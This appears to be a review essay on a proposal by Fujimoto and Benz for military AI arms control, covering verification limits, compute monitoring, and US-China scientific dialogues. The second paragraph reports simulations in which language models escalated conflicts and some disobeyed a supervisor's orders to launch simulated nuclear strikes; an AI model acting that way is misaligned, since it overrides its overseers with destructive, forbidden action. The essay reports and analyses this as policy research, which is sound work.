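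Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. They used a detector that picked up the different patterns of neutrons the warheads emitted. No instrument can do the same for an AI model. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince other experts, let alone a rival government.

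Fujimoto and Benz are especially worried about models that help commanders make decisions. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, and a few outcomes included nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and behaviour in a simulation may not match behaviour in a war. But if such behaviour persists, two governments could sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country should want its enemies to keep people in charge of their weapons.

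They propose research on monitoring how much computing power goes into military AI, using equipment that would reveal tampering. They would limit the monitoring to military systems to avoid burdening civilian research. It would work best if more computing power reliably made military systems more dangerous, which they admit is only a hypothesis.

A bigger difficulty is that a limit on computing for military projects would miss the most capable models, such as Gemini and Claude. Companies have already trained these models for civilian customers, and an army needs relatively little extra computing to use them. Extending the limit to general models would bring back the objections from industry that Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.

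They discuss other objections fairly. Inspections might show an enemy where a country is weak. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has never had an inspection system, partly because so many companies and governments do research that could serve either medicine or war. Software is even harder to inspect because it is easy to copy and changes quickly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, which suggests that governments have little interest in new treaties.

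Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. Urgency is a reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't make one more likely. They are more convincing when they concede that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now" and turn to confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits.

Their proposal could attract people from both sides of the Pentagon dispute, because someone who refuses to build weapons can still work on ways to inspect them. But designing useful inspections would require knowing how armed forces use AI. Most of that information is secret, so researchers would depend on the kind of official access that Anthropic lost.

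### Talks between American and Chinese scientists

Fujimoto and Benz recommend meetings in the tradition of Pugwash, where scientists from rival blocs talked privately and represented only themselves. The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which since 2023 have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None of the red lines covered armies' own use of AI to find and attack targets.

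As with the July letter, scientists from both countries could condemn something neither government defended. The governments went further on one military question in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks a system for coordinating the pace of AI would need only the United States and China at first.

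Physicists in the Cold War talks had an advantage that AI scientists lack. Governments built nuclear weapons, so a physicist who could reach the Kremlin or the White House could reach the people who controlled them. Private companies build the most advanced AI, so a meeting without their researchers would lack much of the relevant knowledge. Those researchers would have to protect trade secrets from each other as well as military secrets from the other country.
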